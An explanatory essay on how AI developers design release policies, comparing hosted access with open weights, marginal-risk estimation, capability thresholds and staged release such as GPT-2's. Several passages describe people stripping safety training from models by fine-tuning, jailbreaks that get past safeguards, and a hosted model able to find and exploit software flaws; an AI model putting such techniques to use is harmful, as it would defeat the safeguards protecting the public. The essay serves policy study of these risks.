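# Designing AI release policies that keep a model's benefits and limit its harms

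## What is a release policy, and what can it control?

A release policy is the set of rules on who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, in what form, on what terms, and what its developer says about it. It can be as simple as a licence file beside a download link, or it can include identity checks, filters, staff who read applications and a plan for switching the model off. Developers need such rules because capable models are mostly dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a model that writes convincing business letters can also write convincing fraudulent ones. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* ("E2E" stands for end-to-end, meaning the chatbot learns to reply directly from examples of conversation), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) treated this as a design problem for chatbot developers. They asked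 whether developers can write a policy that keeps a model's good effects while limiting the bad ones.

### Weights, hosted access and open weights

How much a developer can control depends first on what it releases. A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, billions of them in a big model, until the model continues text well, and the adjusted weights hold what it has learned. Producing the weights takes enormous resources, but changing them afterwards takes very little, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, which can improve a model's grasp of legal vocabulary or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

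Under hosted access, the developer keeps the file on its own computers. People use the model through a web page or an app, or write programs that send it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one piece of software calls another. They get answers without access to the weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the file and anyone can download it. Many such releases are not "open source" in the traditional sense because they leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Releasing the weights also has "no undo button," as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely.

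Anyone who downloads a published model still needs hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors even in compressed form. At about $25,000 each, they cost $200,000 before the price of a server. This expense is only a partial barrier to misuse, because users can rent the processors or run a smaller model. The same paper mentions a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. Downloadable models are also only several months behind the best closed models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

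### The framework of 2021

Dinan, then at Facebook's AI research group, and her co-authors were concerned about failures such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down in 2016 after it produced offensive language. Other chatbots had agreed with users' hateful remarks or given dangerous medical advice. Withholding a model also caused problems. Google cited safety when it declined to offer a public demo of its chatbot Meena, and because it did not publish the model either, other researchers had trouble reproducing the work.

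The framework has eight elements: intended use, audience, envisioned impact, investigation of that impact, wider viewpoints, policies, transparency, and feedback that improves the model. Dinan and colleagues offered it to guide deliberation and did not want it to block beneficial research except in extreme circumstances.

The "guard-railing policy" comes sixth on the list, and it wouldn't make sense earlier, because researchers can't say which uses the policy should exclude until they have stated an intended use. For example, if they publish a model so that others can check their results, building a commercial product on it falls outside the intended use, and they may want terms that prevent it.

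The size and expertise of the audience both affect what a release policy needs. A policy for tens of people can rely on personal contact, which is impractical for millions. Someone who downloads a model's weights probably knows how such systems fail, but a visitor to a chat page may not, so a policy for the general public has to include a plain explanation of what to expect.

To assess impact, the researchers first imagine the benefits and harms, then try to measure them. They can use automatic tests or human raters to estimate how often the model misbehaves and in what circumstances. They can also try it out on a small group that resembles the eventual audience. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates will often be poor, since the consequences of a piece of research may take years to appear. They also warn against deciding on imagined harms without considering the benefits.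 When the estimates are poor, a developer has good reason to prefer measures it can tighten or relax later. Hosted access and open weights differ most in how much they allow such changes.

### A model for researchers

In one of the framework's two hypothetical cases, researchers have trained a dialogue model with several billion parameters, or weights, on mostly English conversations from the internet. They have published a paper and now want to share the weights with other academics. The suggested measures are a restrictive licence, release by request and staged release.

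A restrictive licence forbids certain uses, such as commercial ones. It gives the owner legal grounds for complaint and takes almost no work at release. It mainly restricts people who read and obey it, including those whose projects would have done no harm. Someone with bad intentions can ignore it, and the owner may never find out, because they can't see what happens on other people's computers.

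Release by request is a form of vetted access, in which users get a model only after a check of their identity, organisation or purpose. Applicants write to the model's owners and explain their plans. This preserves reproducibility, since serious researchers can still get the model, and it may prevent some unintended uses. Dinan and colleagues single out the labour involved as a drawback, because somebody has to read each detailed plan and decide. More useful models attract more applicants and so create more work, which a university group has no department to handle. Hurried reviewers will probably treat affiliation as a proxy for good faith. Applicants also lose time, and the owners check them only once, before sending the model file.

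Staged release means putting out a model in steps, with a decision between steps, as OpenAI did with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The owners hold back the version with the highest expected impact while they study the others. This allows time for investigation, and it works best if early users have plenty of chances to report what they find. The drawback is that researchers who need the withheld version have to wait for it.

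Meta soon combined two of these measures. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) published language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest in the family, with 175 billion, on request. Access was open to academics, to people affiliated with government, civil society or academic organisations, and to industrial research laboratories. The researchers objected that existing paid APIs gave outsiders no access to the full weights, which made the models hard to study. But request systems also tend to leave out independent researchers with no institution, who have no obvious place on Meta's list of eligible applicants.

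### A demo for the public

In the other case, the same researchers keep the weights private but want to offer their model through a chat page so that non-experts can see what it does well and badly. Dinan and colleagues propose limiting access to a small group of users above a certain age, with a password, a cap on the number of unique users, and the option for the researchers to revoke access.

An age limit protects children from unsuitable replies. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that read out a news article declaring Santa Claus dead. But properly checking a user's age requires personal data, and the paper lists both privacy and unreliable verification among the drawbacks of such limits. A box that says "I am over 18" avoids the privacy problem but is very weak evidence of age.

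A password limits the demo to an invited group, at least until someone shares the password. Because people tend to invite others like themselves, this restriction tends to exclude the wider range of people the demo is meant to reach.

A cap on users limits the damage from an unforeseen failure, but it also makes rare failures harder to find. If a model produces something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a demo that stops after 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

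Revocable access lets the researchers block an abusive user, or take the whole demo down for repairs when they discover a new kind of harm. To do this, they need someone to monitor how people use the demo, which takes staff time and reduces users' privacy. Closing the demo also cuts off harmless users.

Meta built a similar demo. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), its researchers say they followed the 2021 framework. They published the 3-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of the chatbot, shared the 175-billion-parameter version by request, and opened a website to adults in the United States who accepted the terms. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks messages it classifies as dangerous, checked both the user's messages and the bot's. When it flagged one, the bot changed the subject.

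Users flagged 0.04% of 15,088 messages from the small model as rude or inappropriate (about 6 messages), and 0.16% of 9,197 from the largest (about 15). These figures are encouraging, but they are closer to a minimum than an estimate because users rated only about 7% of messages. No demo ran without the restrictions for comparison, so the separate effects of the age limit and the classifier are unknown. Users were rude more often than the bot was. Paid raters judged 31% of a sample of human messages to be bad, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. A policy for a public demo has to account for users who are trying to make the demo fail.

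### From fully closed to fully open

The two cases occupy only part of a wider range. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels, based on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
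- **Hosted:** people use it through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- **Cloud-based or API:** outside programs can call it, and sometimes fine-tune it, as with OpenAI's GPT-3. (Hosted access in the broad sense covers this level and the one above.)
- **Downloadable:** the weights are available but other parts, such as the training data, may not be.
- **Fully open:** everything is available, as with BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers built in the open.

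Moving down the list makes outside audits and research easier but control harder, while moving up concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems. Separately from the level, a developer can gate access by selecting who gets it. Solaiman considers gates unreliable for downloads, because researchers share files within their circles, but still a useful obstacle. Weights can also leak before their planned release, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did 12 days after its makers first offered hosted access.

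The gradient describes a developer's release options well, though one of its levels, staged release, is really a schedule that a developer can follow at several of the others. Toh and Jain (2026) raise a more serious objection in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, arguing that release levels leave out how capable the model is and who is asking for it. They would publish the weights of small teaching models, require registration for stronger ones, and limit the most capable to vetted organisations, with public bodies rather than developers assigning the tiers. The proposal has not yet been tried, but the point about capability seems right. Releasing the weights of a system that finds software flaws is a very different decision from releasing those of a weak grammar checker, even though the release level is the same.

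### Using the tool without holding the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why hosting a model gives a developer much more control. A model is a tool that people can use, but it is also information, stored in a file that they can copy and inspect. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to make an altered version.

Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work for users who had only the published files, but others found substitute code online and got it running. Leaving out more or less of the release could not have allowed the good uses while blocking the harmful ones.

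With structured access, the developer needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may do what, through either software or procedures. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data, but that would make the model worse for everybody. A procedural control would be to turn away users who plan to diagnose. OpenAI used procedural controls for GPT-3, treating keyword extraction as generally safe, banning spam, and judging uses such as social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting round those rules. For example, the developer keeps the weights secret and limits the number of queries so that nobody can train a copy on the answers.

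Safety training can fail even when the provider keeps the model's weights private. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a closed model through the provider's fine-tuning service. But a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the weights.

The obvious political drawback of structured access is that the developer decides who gets what access. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each person use it freely but gives the public no say in how others use it, and that governments or civil society bodies could set the access rules. The first argument is a fair correction to loose talk of "democratising" AI, but the second depends on someone setting those rules. Until then, a developer with a commercial interest decides, and outside researchers study the model on the developer's terms.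 Shevlane suggests a partial remedy for the researchers, in which they upload an analysis tool and the developer runs it on the private model and sends back the results.

A developer's options after release therefore depend mostly on where the model file is. Toh and Jain note that a download ends the developer's control "with respect to that copy", so the developer keeps some influence over later downloads and versions.

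| Measure | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use the model | Yes, at some cost to their privacy | No, when people run it on their own computers |
| Limit how much one user generates | Yes | No |
| Cut off an abusive user | Yes, by blocking the account | No; the developer can only refuse further downloads where it requires an account |
| Enforce the terms of use | Yes, by monitoring and blocking | Only by legal action, if it learns of the breach |
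| Add or repair a safety classifier | Yes, for all users at once | It can publish one, but users can switch it off |
| Withdraw a capability that proves harmful | Yes | Only from future versions |
| Correct the model | Yes, though a silent change can upset users' work | It can publish a new version; old copies still run |
| Discontinue the model | Yes | It can remove its own download page; existing copies remain |
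| Issue warnings and collect reports of harm | Yes, inside the product | Yes, on a public page that users may never visit |

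## How should the benefits of access be weighed against the harm?

The choice between, for example, publishing a model's weights and offering the model only to vetted users depends on how much harm each option would add to what would occur anyway with existing tools. Researchers usually call this added harm marginal risk. Counting every harm that people could do with the model would overstate the case for restriction, because people committed fraud, spread propaganda and broke into computers long before language models existed. If a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, and a web search turns up an equally good explanation, releasing the chatbot adds very little to burglary.

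### Estimating added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for estimating added harm. They wrote it for models with open weights and borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, where analysts write down who might attack a system and how. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time. One of their own examples is the use of image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent:

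1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources. Here the culprits are typically individuals or online groups, and they target people they know as well as public figures.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** People had long made such pictures with Photoshop. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
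3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **Look for evidence of added harm.** Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Once somebody shares the tuned version, people without any skill can use it, and there are documented victims.
5. **Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't feasible. Cracking down on versions tuned for this purpose is.
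6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already published.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerably to this harm. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for security flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. Under step six, they noted that this conclusion assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

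Those assumptions now look much less reliable. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI hosts Astra, so this is not direct evidence about open-weight models, but open models have tended to follow the best closed ones within months. An early-2024 estimate of added harm is therefore a poor guide to a release decision today, even if it was right at the time.

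Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A typical gap is that researchers show an open model gives accurate facts about dangerous pathogens but don't check whether the same facts are on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that did make the comparison and found that language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but a developer can't use it to determine how much of the danger comes from the release.

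### The decision rule

The six steps cover only the harms. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and leaves out what people lose when a developer holds a model back. A developer can fill this gap by choosing the release option with the highest benefit after subtracting the added harm. Under this rule, restriction is worthwhile when the added harm it avoids exceeds the benefit it loses.

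The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the rule works.

| Situation | Option | Benefit | Added harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No equal model exists | Open release | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| No equal model exists | Vetted access | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| An equal rival model is already out | Open release | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| An equal rival model is already out | Vetted access | 55 | 1 | 54 |

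When the model is the only one of its kind, vetting users avoids 55 units of harm but loses 45 units of benefit, because it keeps out many harmless users. Vetting has a net benefit of 50 units, compared with 40 for open release. If an equally capable rival is already available, most criminals would use the rival anyway, so vetting avoids only 14 units of harm and still loses 45 units of benefit. Open release then has a net benefit of 85 units, compared with 54 for vetting.

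The second result assumes that the rival model reduces the new model's added harm but not its added benefit. If criminals can use the rival, honest users can too, so the added benefit may also be smaller. Suppose the rival already supplies three quarters of the benefit. Open release then nets 25 − 15 = 10, while vetted access nets about 14 − 1 = 13, so vetting is again the better option. A developer that lowers its estimate of harm because of existing models should discount the benefit in the same way, unless its model offers something the rival doesn't, such as a licence that permits research or better performance in a neglected language.

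The answer is also sensitive to small errors. In the first situation, if the added harm of open release were 50 rather than 60, the two options would tie. Nobody can estimate such quantities to within a sixth. Dinan and colleagues warned in their 2021 framework that people's judgments of risk are biased, and each team involved in a release has its own reasons to lean one way. A product team has spent a year on the model and wants to see it used. A safety team will get the blame for a disaster but not for the many small projects that restricting access prevented. Having the two teams write down separate estimates before they meet would at least show how far apart they are.

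Subtracting harms from benefits also overlooks that the people who gain are often not the people who suffer. A hobbyist's enjoyment of a free image generator does not compensate a teenager whose classmates used it to make fake nudes of her. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and weak on public goods and on harms that nobody can quantify. It mentions robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, as one alternative. The planner tests each option against many plausible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in most of them. This method remains largely untested for AI releases. Subtraction is still useful for showing what the parties disagree about, as long as nobody treats the result as a measurement.

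### Added to what?

Estimates of added harm depend heavily on the baseline, the state of the world the developer compares against. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

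The difference grows with each release. Suppose ten models come out, and each causes 5 more units of harm than the one before (these figures are also invented). Every release looks minor when measured against its predecessor, but the tenth is 50 units above the original baseline. Several authors compare this to the frog in slowly heating water.

Some developers go further and take their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle severe risks. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company using this baseline might weaken its safeguards after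 a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

This makes some sense, as Williams and colleagues accept, because a safeguard protects few people if criminals can avoid it by switching products. But the company has to know how capable the rival model is and how well its maker protects it. Companies struggle to determine how capable even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because some are invisible from outside and companies keep others secret.

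The argument also applies only to some harms. A determined fraudster will switch to the rival model, but a person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for the least safe one. Such accidents probably rise with the number of people exposed, so a second unsafe product adds harm. Williams and colleagues also note that someone can combine two models with slightly different abilities to do more damage than either allows alone. In the worked example, then, the drop in added harm from 60 to 15 is plausible for deliberate misuse but much less so for accidents.

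People also disagree about whether marginal reasoning is acceptable at all when the total danger is high. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The post argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. A reply questions this arithmetic with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer stops, it falls to 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Stopping therefore removes only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

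The reply is right about the numbers, but those numbers strengthen the original complaint. Each of the three companies could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the world faced near-certain disaster. The harm a single company adds is the right measure for its own decision if the others won't change course, but not for a regulator, who can stop all three.

A rival model should also count in the baseline only to the extent that people can use it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (whether a developer has released something) from access (whether a given person can use it). They break access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (such as a working interface) and utility (for example, whether the model handles the user's language). For most people in early 2025, GPT-4 was more accessible than Llama 3.1 405B, even though GPT-4's weights were secret.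 Running Llama at home required the $200,000 of processors mentioned earlier, while anyone with an account could send GPT-4 text for $10 per million tokens (word fragments) and get text back for $30 per million.

Hardware requirements affect both the benefits and the harms of an open model. A university laboratory that can neither buy nor rent the hardware for a huge model gets little of the benefit its developer advertises. A model that needs a rack of machines gives a government agency an alternative but does little for a lone amateur until somebody builds an easy app on top of it. Solaiman and colleagues cite deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on image models and which minors have used against each other. A developer that claims "the capability is already out there" should be able to specify who can already use it.

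### The case for openness

The strongest argument for open weights is that they let outsiders study the model properly. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research on security, safety and the inner workings of models require the weights. Closed developers also regularly retire models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat, and their safeguards can block legitimate work. For instance, researchers who wanted to simulate behavior in online communities needed a model that would produce toxic speech, as real people do. If outside study makes later models safer, restricting access now increases future harm, and developers who weigh only the effects of the current release will overlook this.

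Those who favour restriction can answer that researchers don't always need published weights, and that weights alone are not enough to answer some questions. To find out how a model acquired a bias, for example, researchers need the training data, which open developers often don't release. For other questions, a developer could give selected researchers deep access under supervision, but it would then be choosing who examines its model (a later section looks at who gets left out).

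A second benefit is competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, more than most small firms and universities can afford. With open weights, they can adapt a finished model and compete in the market for applications. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to another company. And if businesses build on many different models, a single fault is less likely to affect all of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that became major security risks because so many computers used chips from the same few makers.

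The effect of open weights on competition has limits. Releasing weights doesn't make the market for AI chips less concentrated, and open developers usually don't see how people use their models, so they have less to learn from when they build the next one. Open weights also depend on a developer that can afford to train the model and is willing to give it away, and a company can stop releasing weights whenever its strategy changes.

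The broadest argument for wider access is that it distributes power. When a handful of companies host the models that people use to find information and talk to each other, those companies decide what the models may say. Kapoor and colleagues see open weights as a way to spread that power, because other developers can change a model's behaviour to suit their own users and values. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, likewise count unequal decision-making power among the downsides of too much restriction.

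Shevlane's reply, that publishing a model gives the public no say in how others use it, seems correct for harms such as fake sexual images but less convincing for political control. A government that wanted to suppress criticism could pressure three hosting companies far more easily than thousands of people with copies of the model, and no access committee offers the same protection. Leaving this benefit out of the calculation because it is hard to quantify would treat it as worth nothing.

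### The case for restriction

The central argument for restriction is that a developer can't recall published weights, so keeping the model hosted preserves the choice to publish later. The earlier example shows how valuable that choice can be. Suppose the added harm of open release is equally likely to be 20 or 100, an average of 60. Immediate open release then has an average net benefit of 40, compared with 50 for permanent vetting. But a developer could also vet users for six months, learn which figure is right, and publish only if it is 20. The net benefit would be 100 − 20 = 80 half the time and 50 the other half, an average of 65, less whatever users lose by waiting.

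This advantage disappears if the developer learns nothing during the wait, or if it never intended to publish. Supporters of openness have good reason to ask for a date and a test in advance, since a company that earns money from hosted access has a motive to keep finding the evidence insufficient. They can also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who warn against assuming that closed releases are intrinsically safer, because people can get round the safeguards on hosted models too. Open release should therefore be compared with hosted access as it actually performs.

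A release could do good every day for years and still be a mistake if it gave one group the help it needed to cause a pandemic. The expected harm from such a rare but very large disaster is its probability multiplied by its size. Suppose that in the case with a rival model, where open release led by 31 units, open release also carries a small chance of a disaster worth 50,000 units, which vetting would prevent. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, this adds 5 units of expected harm, and open release is still better. At 1 in 1,000, it adds 50 units, and vetting is better. No experiment can tell these two probabilities apart before a disaster happens.

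Opponents of restriction reply that anyone can justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. The six steps help prevent this by requiring people to explain who would cause the harm, how they would do it, and why existing barriers would fail. But Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method cannot account for "unknown unknowns", and a developer that publishes weights accepts those risks permanently. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when a model's abilities are new and there is least experience to go on. It weakens as comparable models spread without causing the feared harms.

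The US government had to weigh these arguments after a 2023 executive order asked the Department of Commerce for a report on open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA used marginal risk as its standard and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but action after a warning sign can apply only to later models. The policy therefore works only if monitoring detects a dangerous ability before someone publishes a model that has it.

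### Capability thresholds

Large developers rarely put figures on harm. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to severe harm. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at that scale or cost, with tools from before frontier AI, such as those of 2021.

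Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited use of 2021's tools would. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

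A threshold like this tests for added harm against a fixed baseline. It leaves out the benefit side of the decision rule, presumably because a disaster on that scale would outweigh almost any benefit of releasing the model without safeguards.

Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the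 evidence about Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

So the threshold had expensive consequences. OpenAI also acted on a result it could not rule out, without waiting for proof, which is the right approach when tests are uncertain. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which controls were sufficient for work to continue. It also announced in August that it would revise the framework.

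Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has thresholds for similar dangers. One applies to models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises safety classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users, and continual testing for jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past the safeguards). A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing a world with the model to one with only the best AI of 2023.

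Unlike OpenAI's thresholds, Anthropic's policy explicitly requires the company to weigh benefits. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company.

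These rules replaced a stricter promise when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The three-developer calculation shows why a company might believe this, and why it is dangerous if every company does. The extra approvals are only a modest check, since both bodies belong to Anthropic's own governance.

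Older industries set limits on harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. By contrast, crossing a capability threshold shows only that a model could contribute to a harm. The likelihood of that harm depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and how well society can respond. Capability thresholds also miss harms that don't depend on unusual ability, such as discrimination.

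AI developers can't copy the aviation approach directly because they have no long accident record from which to calculate a rate, but they could define their limits more clearly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the median score across companies was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its wording was subjective. The frameworks are also hard to compare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, but they differ in how they define thresholds, how often companies test their models, and how much margin companies leave between a test result and the limit.

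### Matching access to the model and the user

Thresholds apply to the most capable models, and most releases fall far below them. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, also covers less capable models. On its website, a developer picks one of three model types: specialised (such as a music generator), advanced or general-purpose (such as a chatbot or voice cloner), or frontier. The developer then picks one of four release types: open access, restricted hosted access, closed development, or a research release. The site returns a list of practices for that combination. Developers should choose the more capable type if a model could fit two, and repeat the process after a major update.

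For an openly released specialised model, the minimum includes internal safety tests, public documentation and safety features that users can't easily remove, where these make sense for the model. Partnership on AI also recommends that the developer try to undo its own safeguards by fine-tuning before release, but doesn't include this in the minimum. Leaving it optional seems too lenient for open weights, because outsiders will certainly try it (a later section covers what such tests have found). The middle category is also so broad that it groups a scientific model with a text-to-speech program, although releasing one could add far more harm than releasing the other. The guidance is more useful as a checklist for a team without a safety department than as a way to decide whether to release.

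It also leaves open who should get access, a question Kembery and Reed try to answer. They found that companies often made these decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. For instance, OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. Kembery and Reed propose that every developer publish a "Responsible Access Policy", a written procedure for deciding which groups get which kind of access.

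The procedure uses a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and public AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the general public. The columns are kinds of access: a chat page, an API for getting answers, an API for fine-tuning, and the weights. For each of the 16 cells, the developer tests what the model can do with that access and assesses the group's needs, skills and resources. It then records whether the evidence suggests that access would be safe and beneficial, suggests that the risks outweigh the benefits, or is too weak to support either conclusion. In the terms used above, each cell gets its own estimate of benefit and added harm, so the same model could be open to everyone through a chat page while only auditors may fine-tune it.

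Kembery and Reed also want the developer to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing each kind of access, and to set the strength of evidence it will require. Businesses and researchers could then plan around the rules, and outsiders could notice when a company broke them. If the evidence for a cell is unclear, the developer could give the group trial access through a closely monitored API. A trial is possible for every column except the weights, where Kembery and Reed advise particular caution.

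The main drawback is that even a large company would find it burdensome to complete sixteen assessments for every important model and repeat them as users become more skilled. A small developer could reasonably fill in only the cells it is thinking of opening. Kembery and Reed also expect that predicting the behaviour of malicious groups will be difficult. They warn that a vague policy could do damage by reducing the appetite for legislation without improving access decisions. They therefore ask companies to define terms such as "research organisation" and "trusted third party" precisely enough for an outsider to check whether an applicant qualifies.

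## Does releasing a model in stages reduce harm?

Releasing a model in stages can reduce harm by letting the developer learn from each stage before deciding on the next, and by giving other people time to prepare. These aims often conflict. To learn how people misuse a model, a developer needs a broad set of early users, including some who will misuse it, but to give defenders a head start, it has to keep those people out. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages mainly to learn, while Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview mainly to give others time to prepare.

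### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions it had trained. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company said it feared people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over nine months, from smallest to largest, because larger versions tended to write more coherently.

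| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated edition |

The sample texts OpenAI released in May let researchers train software to recognise the output of the two largest versions three and six months before the company published them. OpenAI's own detector eventually caught about 95% of text from the largest model. The company reasonably considered this too low to rely on alone. If the detector also misjudged 5% of human writing, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

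OpenAI also gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Each partnership took extensive negotiation. The University of Oregon tested GPT-2 for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after someone had fine-tuned the model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for several ideologies.

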